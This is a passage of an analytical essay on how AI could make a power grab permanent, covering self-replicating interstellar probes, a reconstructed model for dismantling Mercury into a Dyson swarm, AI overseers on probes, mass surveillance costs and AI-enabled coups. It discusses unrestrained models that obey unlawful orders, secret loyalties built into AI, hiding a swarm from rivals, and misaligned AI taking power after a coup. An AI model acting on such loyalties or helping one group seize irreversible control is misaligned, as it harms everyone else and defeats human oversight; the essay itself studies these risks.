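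A slow launch can be overtaken, and so reversed, for a very long time, provided that somebody notices it and can still build something faster. Secrecy would make this harder, and so would launching many probes. Because each slow launch takes few resources, an owner could send a thousand probes to a thousand stars, and the pursuers would have to catch all of them. Armstrong and Sandberg discuss a mass exodus of this kind as a way for a group to escape a dominant power.

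They also expect the dominant power to respond by sending "police probes" everywhere first. If those probes copied themselves, the response would be as irreversible as the launch it was meant to prevent. Interceptors that can't copy themselves would avoid this problem.

An actor with modest resources could therefore manage only the slow, reversible version of the project with a 500-tonne replicator. But a 1-kilogram replicator that could brake without a rocket would need about 126 gigawatt-hours to reach 10 percent of the speed of light, only twice as much as the slow 500-tonne probe. Others would then have at most 39 years to send a craft that could arrive first, even if it flew at almost the speed of light. An AI able to design such a small probe could allow many more actors to make an irreversible launch, although they would still need a suitable launcher.

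### What more factories can't supply

A slow journey saves energy but makes reliability much harder. Freitas allows about 20 tonnes of repair equipment and spare parts for every 450 tonnes of payload over 50 years. At that rate, a 500-tonne replicator would need 19 tonnes for a 43-year journey at 10 percent of the speed of light, and 19,000 tonnes for a 43,000-year journey at 30 kilometers a second. A dormant machine should wear out more slowly than a working one, so 19,000 tonnes is probably too high. But no one has built a machine that still works after a thousand years, and no one can test one for 43,000 years before launch.

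An owner with plenty of energy can avoid part of this problem by sending the probe faster, but dust then becomes more dangerous. A grain five thousandths of a millimeter across, an example Ellery uses, would hit a probe traveling at a tenth of the speed of light with about 450 joules, roughly the energy of a pistol bullet.

Ellery argues that a self-replicating machine can also repair itself, because a machine that can make all its own parts can replace them. The argument works well for a factory on an asteroid, but a probe between the stars has no ore and almost no sunlight, so it can only use what it brought or recycle what has broken.

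The factory may also have to adapt to conditions at its destination. Freitas sized it for a moon with the composition of an average asteroid. There it would have to dig up 3,860 kilograms of ore a second for 500 years, about two-thirds of it just to get enough molybdenum. On a moon with half as much molybdenum, it would have to dig 66 percent more ore or redesign its parts around another metal. The AI would have to choose between these options by itself, because sending a question to Earth from Proxima Centauri and getting an answer would take 8.6 years. Instruments could probably reveal some of the conditions in advance, but not whether the ore would jam the crusher.

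The AI would therefore have to keep adapting and debugging after launch, without the engineers. A model good enough to operate a factory perfected by someone else might well fail at this.

Freitas suggests rehearsing the whole cycle in our own solar system first. At his pace this would take 1,000 years, but a factory that doubled every year could do it in a few decades at most. A trial at another star would take longer to give results, because the first report from a probe traveling at 10 percent of the speed of light could not reach Earth until 47 years after launch. Someone with a lot of industry could send many different designs at once and need only one to work, so each could be less reliable, but this would not help much if they all shared a mistake.

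The AI on board doesn't have to be finished at launch, either. Ellery notes that the builders could broadcast improvements to a probe already on its way. An owner with only an older unrestrained model could launch with that and transmit a better one decades later, if they had one by then and the probe's computers could run it. But if the probe accepted new software from Earth, anyone who gained control of the transmitter and its codes could order it to shut down.

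## Collecting the Sun's energy and claiming the solar system

The owner of a Dyson swarm could launch a heavy replicator toward another star in minutes, but would already have far more energy than everyone else combined. Claiming the Sun could therefore determine the future even if no probe ever left the solar system.

The physicist Freeman Dyson, who popularized the idea in 1960, imagined a civilization rearranging a Jupiter-sized planet around its star. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) cites Dyson's estimate that taking Jupiter apart would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years. An economy growing by about 1 percent a year would reach the necessary scale in 3,000 to 4,000 years.

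Mercury is a much easier target. Pulling it apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun gives off in 79 minutes.

### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg describe how an automated industry could do this within decades. Machines on Mercury dig up rock, and electric launchers throw it into space, where factories turn it into solar collectors. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, so the machines can dig faster. The plan makes five assumptions:

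- The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch as usable power on Mercury.
- The project starts with 1 square kilometer of solar panels on the surface.
- A tenth of the power lifts material, and the rest goes to chemical processing and losses.
- Turning material into working collectors takes five years.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

On these assumptions, the machines finish taking Mercury apart after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass removed in the last four years. The final material takes another five years to process, so the swarm is complete after about 36 years.

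Armstrong and Sandberg give the assumptions and the result but not the equations, so what follows is a reconstruction. Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,000 watts per square meter. A square meter of collector delivers a third of that, and a tenth of what it delivers, about 300 watts, lifts material. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 million joules, so each square meter lifts some 1,055 kilograms a year. Half of that is usable, and a finished collector weighs 3.92 kilograms per square meter. Each square kilometer of collector therefore lifts enough material for

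k = 1,055 × 0.5 / 3.92 ≈ 135

more square kilometers a year. If processing takes τ years and the swarm grows at a steady rate r, then

r = k × e^(−rτ).

The exponential appears because the collectors that start operating today are made from material that a smaller swarm lifted τ years ago. A full swarm covers 4.2 × 10^16 square kilometers, so growing from one square kilometer takes about ln(4.2 × 10^16) / r, or 38.3 / r years.

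| Processing delay | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time | Time to a full swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.98 | 8.5 months | 39 years |
| 1 year | 3.6 | 2.3 months | 11 years |
| 1 month | 22 | 12 days | 21 months |

The first row comes close to Armstrong and Sandberg's 36 years, although the formula simplifies the first few years, when growth comes in bursts.

The swarm's doubling time is much shorter than the five-year delay, because each collector lifts material for 135 others every year, and five years' worth of material is always on its way to becoming collectors. Growing from a single square kilometer to a full swarm takes 55 doublings, which would take about 275 years if the swarm doubled only every five years.

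Once growth is under way, a better factory that shortens the processing delay helps much more than a larger initial investment. Starting with 1,000 square kilometers of panels instead of one would let an owner finish about seven years sooner, while cutting processing from five years to one would save 28 years.

### What the plan leaves out

The square kilometer of panels is a small part of what the project needs at the start. It supplies 3 gigawatts, enough to lift about a million tonnes a year on these assumptions, but the calculation leaves out the mass of the mines, launchers and factories. The lunar factory that NASA's team designed in 1980 was meant to make its own weight in machinery each working year. At that rate, making half a million tonnes of collectors a year would take 500,000 tonnes of factories, or 5,000 of NASA's 100-tonne seed factories. A single seed factory would have to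 double about 12 times before the 31 years could begin.

The same problem is larger at the end, when the machines would remove roughly 60 percent of Mercury in a single year. If factories still made only their own weight in collectors each year, they would have to weigh about a third as much as the planet. Metal sheets are easier to make than machinery, so real factories might make far more than that. But if the factories can't multiply as fast as the collectors, factory growth would limit the speed of the whole project.

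In that case, growing from a 100-tonne seed to a full swarm takes about 60 doublings. That would take 60 years if the industry doubled every year, and less than three years if it doubled every 16 days, which is Binder's limit for a solar power industry on Earth.

The plan may also underestimate the energy it requires. In *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, Smith (2021) designs a much smaller swarm of 5.5 billion mirrors orbiting Mars. Each mirror weighs 290 kilograms and reflects sunlight to ground stations, which send power to Earth. Smith expects the swarm to match the world's 2019 energy use within fifty years of the start of construction.

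Smith allows 10^12 joules for each satellite, including a share of the machinery that makes it. Per kilogram, this is about 19 times what Armstrong and Sandberg allow for a finished collector. With Smith's figure, the time to a full swarm in the reconstruction rises from 39 years to about 73, so even a large error in the energy estimate changes the completion date fairly little.

Launch equipment could be a bottleneck too. Smith's model has one electric launcher that fires every five seconds. Launching 5.5 billion satellites one at a time at that rate would take 870 years, so a fast project would need many launchers or many satellites per shot.

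Smith chose Mars because Mercury is a difficult place to work. Mercury's surface temperature swings between 449 °C and −170 °C, and a spacecraft needs to change its speed by 12.6 kilometers a second to enter orbit there, compared with 2.8 at Mars. With a Starship engine, entering orbit would take about 29 tonnes of propellant at Mercury and just over one at Mars for every tonne that arrives, including the ship's own mass.

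Mercury's iron is mostly in its core. The crust is only about 1 percent iron, though it contains plenty of aluminum and magnesium. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that the first collectors might have to use metals other than iron, that nobody knows how to cool the core while digging it up, and that some scarce elements might have to come from elsewhere.

The AI would have to work without people nearby. According to *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021), an independent robotic factory is beyond current technology, and astronauts would supervise any factory on Mercury. The paper suggests that only a civilization that already had a Dyson swarm might build a fully independent one. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan requires that automation before the swarm can be built.

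Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) points out that people can actively manage a swarm, whereas a solid shell around the Sun would be extremely unstable. Even a finished swarm would need operators to prevent collisions between an enormous number of collectors and replace those that fail, and an older AI model might do this well.

### Too hot to dig

A more basic problem with beaming so much power to one small planet is heat. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that if the Sun's entire output reached Mercury and turned into heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. The material with the highest known melting point, tantalum hafnium carbide, melts at around 4,000 kelvin.

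The machines can therefore use only as much power as Mercury can radiate at a temperature they can survive. The next table applies this limit to Armstrong and Sandberg's plan and shows how long it would take to pull the whole planet apart at a constant temperature, ignoring the years of growth beforehand.

| Highest surface temperature | Time if half the energy lifts rock | Time if a tenth does |
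|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 13,000 years | 120,000 years |
| 2,000 K (rock and iron melt) | 840 years | 7,600 years |
| 3,000 K (rock and iron boil) | 170 years | 1,500 years |
| 4,000 K (the best materials melt) | 52 years | 470 years |

The last column uses Armstrong and Sandberg's assumption that a tenth of the energy lifts material, and counts the rest as heat on the surface. The true figure would be lower if much of the processing happened in orbit, but dismantling a whole planet in 31 years still looks out of reach.

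Lighter collectors would avoid most of this. Armstrong and Sandberg got their figure of 3.92 kilograms per square meter by dividing half of Mercury's mass over the whole sphere, but no collector needs to be that heavy. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest a film a thousandth of a millimeter thick on a network of struts. If collectors weighed a hundredth as much, the swarm would need only 1 percent of Mercury, and the 840 years in the table would fall to 14.

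Such light collectors could even be made from asteroids, which are spread out and so can shed heat much more easily than Mercury. The asteroid belt has less than 1 percent of Mercury's mass, but the lighter swarm would need only about 70 percent of the belt. As with the gas centrifuge, a better design would replace a great deal of industry. However, nobody has shown that a film this thin could hold its shape for decades that close to the Sun.

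An owner who wanted power over other people wouldn't need a full swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors would match the energy use of present-day civilization once they covered 6,700 square kilometers, which would take about eleven years. Heat would not be a problem for a long time after that, because Mercury at 1,000 kelvin can radiate 200,000 times as much power as the world uses today.

### When a temporary lead becomes permanent

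One actor could take control of the long-term future at any of three stages. The first is on Earth, through AI or self-copying machines. If nobody wins there, the next contest is over the Sun's energy, and the last is over other stars. The contest over the Sun probably matters more than the one over other stars, because whoever controls the Sun's energy can launch faster probes than anyone else and interfere with others' launches.

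Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Davidson, connects the first two stages. It begins with the possibility that growth itself speeds up after AI can do all work, since a larger economy can then build more workers. In a simple version, an economy of starting size Y₀ has output

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where k here is a constant that sets the pace. Take two economies, one twice as large as the other. By the time the smaller one has grown by a third, the larger one has doubled and is three times its size. By the time the smaller one has grown by two-thirds, the larger one is six times its size.

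A lead of this kind may not last, because the leader eventually reaches the limits of technology and slows down, and the others catch up. But suppose a country has 90 percent of world output when it becomes possible to claim the solar system, and it claims 90 percent of the solar system. The other countries could later match its technology but still have only a tenth of the solar system's resources.

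Much depends on whether the leader could take more than its proportional share, which Davidson leaves open. A country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of the new resources, especially if others realized that losing the other 40 percent would leave them at its mercy. Or the first to arrive might take nearly everything.

The reconstructed Mercury model gives a rough idea of the advantage of starting first. For two actors with the same technology and initial investment, one of whom starts later, the table shows the ratio of the leader's collectors to the follower's once both swarms are growing steadily.

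| Processing delay | Leader starts one month earlier | One year earlier | Five years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.1 | 2.7 | 140 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 37 | 70 million |
| 1 month | 6 | 3 billion | Swarm already complete |

If the leader had spent $500 million, a rival five years behind would have to spend about $70 billion to catch up, even in the slowest row. The leader could also place collectors closer to the Sun, where they would shade those farther out. Rivals could respond by moving closer still, until one party's collectors could no longer withstand the heat.

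Two actors who start within a month of each other with the same slow technology end up with roughly equal shares, so these figures don't prove that the winner takes all. Actors who understand the table would have strong reason not to let a rival start a year ahead of them, but a race to start first would leave little time for reflection.

### Rivals who copy, trade or notice

Davidson considers several reasons why a leader might fail to pull away. One is that countries trade, so the rest of the world could grow together as one large economy. A country acting alone would then need more than half of world output to pull away. The United States has about a quarter, but Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take it past half, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

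No country makes everything it needs. Cutting off trade might reduce the leading country's output to a third for a while, because it would have to recreate what companies like ASML do. Davidson thinks an ambitious government could accept this. If its economy then doubled every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss.

Davidson finds the spread of technology a more convincing objection. Copying an invention is usually easier than making one, and companies in the leading country would want to sell their products abroad. They would also need foreign factories and workers. For example, an American AI might direct workers in Germany to build advanced robots, which would then be in Germany. Stopping this spread would take a large, coordinated effort, perhaps by a group that had seized power or an alliance trying to outgrow authoritarian countries.

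How much copying helps depends on whether human engineers do it alone or with advanced AI. Suppose technology in the leading country advances a hundred times as fast as normal. If human engineers elsewhere take a year to copy a new machine, the leader will be a century of normal progress ahead by the time they finish. With AI almost as good as the leader's, they would copy faster and stay much closer. An AI six months behind the best could be nearly as useful or almost worthless, depending on how much the best AI improves in six months.

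Davidson also asks whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose the company had $1 trillion of factories and machines and a nine-month monopoly on the best AI, while the rest of the world had about $400 trillion of physical capital. The company would need to double its capital every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson at first thought this unlikely because its capital would probably take about a year to double, but later considered it more plausible because the company's AI might by then be well past human level.

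Secrecy would give a swarm builder more time. The builder could pose as an asteroid mining company, and thin collectors turned edge-on to Earth would be very hard to see. But much of the technology doesn't exist, and developing it would probably take a research program larger than Apollo, which would be difficult to hide. The heat from a large swarm would also reveal it, and *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* looked for such heat around other stars.

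Rivals who did notice could attack. RAND notes that a "first move" in space can mean either striking first or deciding to acquire equipment. A swarm builder would begin by acquiring equipment, but its rivals might respond by striking first. A few square kilometers of panels would be much easier to destroy than a swarm with more power than the rest of civilization.

### Building the swarm and winning the race

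Building a swarm and preventing others from building one require different things. As on the Moon, the hardest part of building is probably inventing a factory that can copy itself. After that, the swarm supplies its own energy and material, and finishing it mainly takes time.

Some forecasts assume that sufficiently capable AI would deal with all this very quickly. *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, from Epoch AI, quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a population of superhuman AI agents to develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI argues that people should think harder about what it takes to build a Dyson sphere. The tables above support that advice. Very capable AI would probably shorten the doubling time, but the project would still need 60 doublings.

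Winning the race depends on how the owner's AI compares with everyone else's. Suppose an owner has a working seed and an older unrestrained model, and its industry doubles every year, so the full swarm takes 60 years. A rival with better AI, whose industry doubles every month, could start with an equal seed 55 years later and finish at the same time. When the rival starts, the slower swarm would cover only a thirty-second of the Sun. In theory, then, a rival could overtake it during most of its construction.

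In practice the rival would have much less time. After about 18 years and 18 doublings, the slow swarm would have grown from 100 tonnes to 26 million tonnes of collectors, enough to match present-day world energy use. Its owner might then be able to use force to keep others out. The rest of the world would have somewhat longer to respond if it kept growing on Earth.

The older model is therefore a poor choice for an open race against frontier AI, though, as on Earth, it could still win if everyone else held back. A society that held back could protect itself fairly cheaply by monitoring Mercury and the asteroids, provided that somebody had the rockets and the authority to act on the findings.

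### What the law allows

Space law doesn't clearly forbid the project, so legal authority is a weak barrier to it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars nations from appropriating celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. According to City AM's *The space economy will not succeed without private ownership*, lawyers agree that the treaty stops governments from owning celestial bodies but disagree about whether it stops private companies.

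The treaty can be read as allowing companies to own what states may not, or as ruling out private ownership because it would limit the freedom of access and use that the treaty guarantees to every country. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* says that until recently, people understood the treaty to rule out all appropriation of land and resources in space, since private property rights depend on states to guarantee them.

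The United States has promoted a more permissive interpretation. Its Artemis Accords, a set of principles first signed in October 2020, affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation." The White House (2021) presented them as a way to encourage investment and sustainable use. The Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, objects that extraction implies ownership or licensing rights, which it considers hard to reconcile with the treaty. It also notes that China and Russia have declined to join.

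The accords' distinction between owning a celestial body and owning material mined from it makes sense for an ordinary mine but not for a project that mines all of Mercury. The treaty's ban on appropriation applies to the planet, not to sunlight, and NASA's Parker Solar Probe already uses solar panels close to the Sun without causing a legal dispute. A builder could therefore take several steps toward a swarm, each with some legal precedent, before taking one that clearly broke the law.

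Clearer rules would help only if someone could enforce them, which becomes much harder once the industry in space no longer needs deliveries from Earth.

### An overseer on every probe

Enforcement becomes harder still beyond the solar system. If someone in another galaxy attacked a neighbor, the news might take millions of years to reach anyone who could respond. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) therefore proposes requiring every probe that leaves the solar system to carry a superintelligent AI overseer, which would remain more powerful than anything else in the colony the probe founded.

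The idea comes from a supplement to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario recommending how to handle advanced AI, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The supplement suggests using such overseers to stop colonies from seizing resources that belong to others. In Forethought's version, they would also prevent colonists from causing suffering on an enormous scale or running experiments that might destroy the universe, if physics allows any. Every probe leaving a colony would have to carry its own copy of the overseer.

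Within those limits, the colonists would govern themselves. The overseer could enforce contracts between colonies around distant stars if both sides asked it to, and perhaps collect taxes for shared projects. It would accept new rules from legitimate authorities, so voters could add a prohibition, and scientists who discovered a new danger could alert every colony.

Forethought acknowledges that this would lock in whatever rules the overseers enforced. Rules that were too broad or too hard to change could prevent moral progress, but someone would find a way around rules that were too narrow or too easy to change. Identical overseers might share a bug, while using many different designs would raise the chance that at least one was faulty. The overseers would also need to watch every large industrial site. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal unless engineers could guarantee that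 the overseers would enforce only the narrow rules.

The guarantee would be very demanding, because an overseer has to stay ahead of any AI that the colonists build later, and nobody could visit to repair it. An older model that could run a mine on Mercury would be far from adequate. Forethought therefore suggests delaying the probes until people have reflected carefully on the rules, and possibly until technology is close to its limits.

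The delay depends on controlling every launch site that could send a fast probe. If an owner launched a probe without an overseer, it would found an unrestrained colony that could send out more probes of the same kind. Whoever controlled the Sun's energy could probably prevent such launches, but the proposal doesn't settle who that should be.

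## Making a political regime permanent

A government on Earth could use AI to keep itself in power, much as an AI overseer on a probe would enforce a few rules in a colony that nobody else could reach. The government could start without inventing a new rocket or a self-copying factory. Its obstacles are mostly other people, because it has to take power from whoever holds it now and then defeat every later attempt to take it back.

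*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI would make it possible to lock in almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It says little about how likely anyone is to try. The regime need not be a dictatorship, and the same methods could protect basic rights or a ban on certain weapons. A government that no revolt could overthrow might still let its citizens change it by voting. It would then not be irreversible in the sense used here, so the worrying case is a regime that also takes away the vote.

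### Three things a permanent regime needs

The regime first needs an exact record of its goals. Written constitutions leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technology they never saw. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing the founders' values in an AI system that has talked through many difficult cases with them. When a new question came up, officials could start a fresh copy, describe the situation and ask for a ruling.

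Keeping such a file intact is easy. If each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of an error at a given point in the file, a majority of three copies will be wrong at that point about once in 3,400 cases, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. An earthquake could damage all the copies in one building, so the regime would keep them in different cities.

The regime also needs servants who stick to its goals. Human officials have ambitions of their own, whereas AI systems might not, if their makers could solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI reliably pursue the goals they intend. The problem is still unsolved, but Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant regime would face an easier version, because its AI would not have to be superhuman or keep up with less obedient competitors. The regime could spend years studying one slow, expensive system.

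Even a loyal system's goals could change as it learns, and it has to keep learning to be useful. The regime could often reset its systems to a state it had already tested. It could use copies that had learned less to supervise those that had learned more, and settle important questions by a vote among many copies. If the copies kept changing their minds because of some argument, the regime could forbid anyone to study it. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and technology altogether.

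Finally, the regime must be impossible to overthrow. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It would then have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, becoming equally powerful or leaving for space.

| What the regime needs | AI it assumes |
|---|---|
| An exact record of its goals | Ordinary digital storage, and roughly human-level judgment to interpret the record |
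| Faithful servants | Human-level AI in every essential job, with goals its makers can check |
| No successful challenger | Human-level AI in very large numbers, and possibly either the best AI in existence or a ban on anything better |

Human level here means the same high standard that Binder sets for an automated economy. Finnveden and colleagues think AI well below this level in some areas might be enough. They consider the first and third parts of their argument solid, except that the regime might one day meet a stronger alien civilization. They are less sure of the second part because they can't rule out every source of drift.

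### What has ended regimes before

No regime has lasted close to a million years. Finnveden and colleagues list four reasons earlier regimes ended, and AI would remove some of these much more directly than others.

Foreign intervention is the hardest threat for a regime to remove. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before it lost a war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies invaded. Foreigners can also undermine a regime without fighting it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because they saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier. Japan had almost given up guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853. The proposed remedy is a world government, or something close to it, that leaves no foreign powers. AI might help someone build one, but a loyal AI in a single country doesn't eliminate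 the countries around it.

Rulers also die, but AI might lead to medicines that stop aging, and an AI system that held the ruler's values would not age at all. Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that if dictators did not age, they would hold power only four years longer on average. Both could be right, since a regime can outlive its dictator and still change course under the next one.

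New technology can change what people value. Farming favored hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Technology would stop causing such changes once nothing important was left to invent, but a regime run by AI could become permanent before then, because a change in its citizens' values would matter only if the regime depended on those citizens.

AI would help a regime most against revolts. Many revolts succeed because soldiers or police join in or stand aside. If loyal AI systems did those jobs, using robots for the physical work, nobody could defect. A revolt would then have to defeat a united regime by force, which it could not do if the regime had a large enough advantage in numbers and weapons.

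### The labor of watching people

Until now, police states have needed many employees and informers. By 1988 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informers, according to BStU, the German agency that kept its files. In a population of 16.4 million, that was one employee for every 180 people and one informer for every 87. At the same ratios, a country of 50 million would need about 277,000 employees and 576,000 informers. A study described in DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) found that the informers acted mainly out of political conviction, which a regime can't easily buy.

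Even the Stasi could not read every letter. According to Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of its records, all mail passed through hidden checkpoints in the sorting offices. Officers in postal uniforms picked out letters whose address or envelope looked suspicious, and sent only those to be opened and copied.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each person writes or says about 7,500 words a day in messages and phone calls. That is around 10,000 tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need half an hour to read one person's daily communications, so covering 50 million people would take about 3 million readers working eight hours a day. At $10,000 a year each, they would cost about $31 billion a year.

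A language model could read the same text for a tiny fraction of that. The next table gives the annual cost for 50 million people at two prices. The lower price is about what providers charged for input to their cheapest models in 2025, and the higher one allows for a better model.

| Tokens per person per day | At $0.10 per million tokens | At $1 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (messages and calls) | $18 million | $180 million |
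| 100,000 (nearly everything a person says, writes and reads) | $180 million | $1.8 billion |

Reading the messages costs between 37 cents and $36.50 per person per year, excluding the cost of collecting them, transcribing speech and acting on the results. Even if this estimate were ten times too low, almost any government could still afford the reading.

A watcher with human-level judgment would be expensive. Finnveden and colleagues note that eight AI chips, which together could perform roughly as many operations as a human brain, cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, one watcher for each person, day and night, would cost $87,600 a year per person, or $4.4 trillion a year for 50 million people. Only a few rich countries produce more than that per person. The price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, so at those rates the annual cost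 per person would fall to $1,000 between 8 and 25 years after 2022. AI might make the price fall faster, and it might also make the regime rich enough to afford the watchers at a higher price.

### Whether reading was ever the binding constraint

Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) argues that governments have collected phone, tax and bank records for decades without being able to use most of them. Even the Soviet KGB lacked the staff to read millions of reports a day. With AI, the police can search all this material in seconds.

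The Stasi's own files are evidence against this, because they show that it knew who the opposition's organizers were, and that knowledge did not save it. *Stasi Report on the Size and Structure of the East German Opposition* (1989), in German History in Documents and Images, shows that in June 1989 the Stasi counted about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 members. It put the leadership at about 600 people and the "hard core" at about 60, and named several of them. Five months later the Stasi's minister was out of office, and in January 1990 a crowd stormed its headquarters.

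In October 1989, 2,192 Stasi officers worked in mail control, only 2.4 percent of the full-time staff. The Stasi may have had little use for reading more mail, or it may have lacked the staff to do it. The June count also left out sympathizers, and its authors blamed the opposition largely on Western governments and journalists. A machine that read everyone's letters might have revealed how many ordinary citizens were fed up with the regime.

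It is hard to see what the Stasi would have done with the news, though. According to a chapter by Helge Heidemeyer in Münkel's *Staatssicherheit* (2015), the Stasi could not change course without clear instructions from the ruling party, and this showed again in 1989. Soviet troops had crushed an uprising in 1953, but in 1989 they stayed in their barracks. By the end, the regime was short of people willing to order a crackdown and troops willing to carry it out.

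Judging who is a threat is a second possible bottleneck, because active dissidents are rare. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) consider a system that is 99 percent accurate in a population where one person in 10,000 is a real threat. In a country of 50 million, it would catch 4,950 of the 5,000 threats but also flag about 500,000 innocent people, so only about one in a hundred people flagged would be a real threat. A stricter threshold would flag fewer innocent people but miss more threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that no amount of computing power can remove this trade-off and that a perfect police state is mathematically impossible.

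They are right about the trade-off but probably overstate how much it protects anyone. A service as large relative to the population as the Stasi would have fewer than two suspects per officer, at least on the first pass. More accurate AI would also reduce the number of suspects. A second, independent check of equal accuracy would leave only about 5,000 innocent people on the list, and a third would leave about 50. Independent checks are hard to get, though, because a model that reads the same messages again tends to repeat its mistakes. And a regime that didn't mind punishing the innocent could punish everyone on the list, if it could survive the anger this caused.

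People also learn to avoid detection. In November 2022, Chinese protesters against pandemic lockdowns held up blank sheets of paper, which left censors no words to ban. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that repression deprives censorship software of training data, because frightened people write less and invent new code words. This is a serious problem for a filter that has to learn from local examples, but probably a smaller one for a general language model, which can often work out what a euphemism means from its context.

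There is some direct evidence that surveillance technology reduces unrest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues compared thousands of incidents of unrest in China with government purchasing contracts. Local unrest led governments to buy more facial-recognition AI, and the purchases then reduced later unrest. But the study covers less than a decade in a state whose police were loyal throughout, so we can't infer from it what would happen if the police were disloyal.

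Iran's government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but the cameras did not stop millions of people from joining protests in all 31 provinces in January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived through extreme violence, using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

Reading limited how many people a police state could watch, and cheap AI has largely removed that limit. But the limit does not seem to have decided whether regimes survived. In both East Germany and Iran, survival depended on whether armed men would act against a crowd. Lian (2026) makes a similar point about AI surveillance in general in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, arguing that a regime still needs people to act on what it sees, and that those people can shirk, disobey or change sides.

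### Seizing power

A coup has the same weakness, because its leaders need soldiers and officials to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could let a very small group do without most of that cooperation. They describe three dangers. Leaders could deploy AI systems loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that a government or an army later relies on. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at tasks such as strategy and hacking.

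An older unrestrained model is no use for the third of these, since other people have better ones. It could matter for the first, because it would not refuse an unlawful order. That obedience would be enough for a head of government whose army already ran on AI, but a private citizen with the same model would still need an army. Armed force is the limiting factor, and it will remain so as long as the weapons are controlled by people or by AI systems that refuse such orders.

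A model that helps anyone who asks isn't loyal to the regime, because it would help the regime's enemies too if they had a copy. To make it loyal, its owner would have to train it to obey one person and then keep others from retraining it.

A usurper would also have to trust the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power, because few humans would be left to keep it in check. A cautious usurper would therefore have reason to prefer an older model, because it would probably be worse at deceiving its owner and people would have had longer to find its faults.

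### Holding power for decades

The Soviet Union lasted almost 70 years and East Germany about 40, so a regime does not need AI to hold power for decades. AI might change how many regimes last that long and how well they govern while in power.

Dictators have usually had to choose between loyal subordinates and competent ones, because a general who wins wars is also well placed to lead a coup. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarizes an argument made with Bruce Schneier that AI offers two ways around this choice. It can monitor officials, for instance by noticing changes in their spending or meetings, or replace them. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, worries about the monitoring, because officials who deliberately work slowly, leak documents or refuse to cooperate have often protected democracy, and an autocrat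 could use AI to find them.

A model some way behind the frontier seems easily capable of monitoring, since much of it consists of comparing records. Replacing officials and police is much harder. An AI that drafts reports can take over part of a ministry's work, but the regime still depends on human police until machines can patrol streets and make arrests.

Several researchers doubt that AI favors autocrats overall. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, observe that AI gives autocrats scale, speed and efficiency but also helps activists organize and expose corruption. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, also dispute that the benefits are one-sided. In *Will AI create permanent dictatorships?*, a discussion published by Truex, the political scientist Molly Roberts expects AI to resemble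 social media, which has helped protesters at some times and repressive governments at others.

This seems right for the present, when both sides have AI and human police and soldiers enforce a regime's orders. It is weaker evidence about a regime that has replaced them with AI. Activists with good AI could still expose such a regime's crimes, but exposure works by persuading someone with power to act, and the regime's own forces could not be persuaded.

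A regime can survive beside stronger neighbors for at least a few decades if it has enough strength to deter an attack. North Korea has survived for more than 70 years next to much richer countries, first under the protection of allies and later with its own nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether deterrence would still work against a rival with far better AI, which might find a way to disable the weapons or defend against them.

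### Holding power indefinitely

Very small risks become important over very long periods. If a regime has a constant chance q of falling in any year, its chance of lasting n years is

(1 − q)^n.

For a regime to have a 90 percent chance of lasting 50 years, q, the annual chance that it ends, can be as high as 1 in 475. For the same chance of lasting through a reflection of 10,000 years, q has to be below about 1 in 95,000, and for a million years, below about 1 in 9.5 million. A regime could therefore look completely secure for a century and still be far from permanent.

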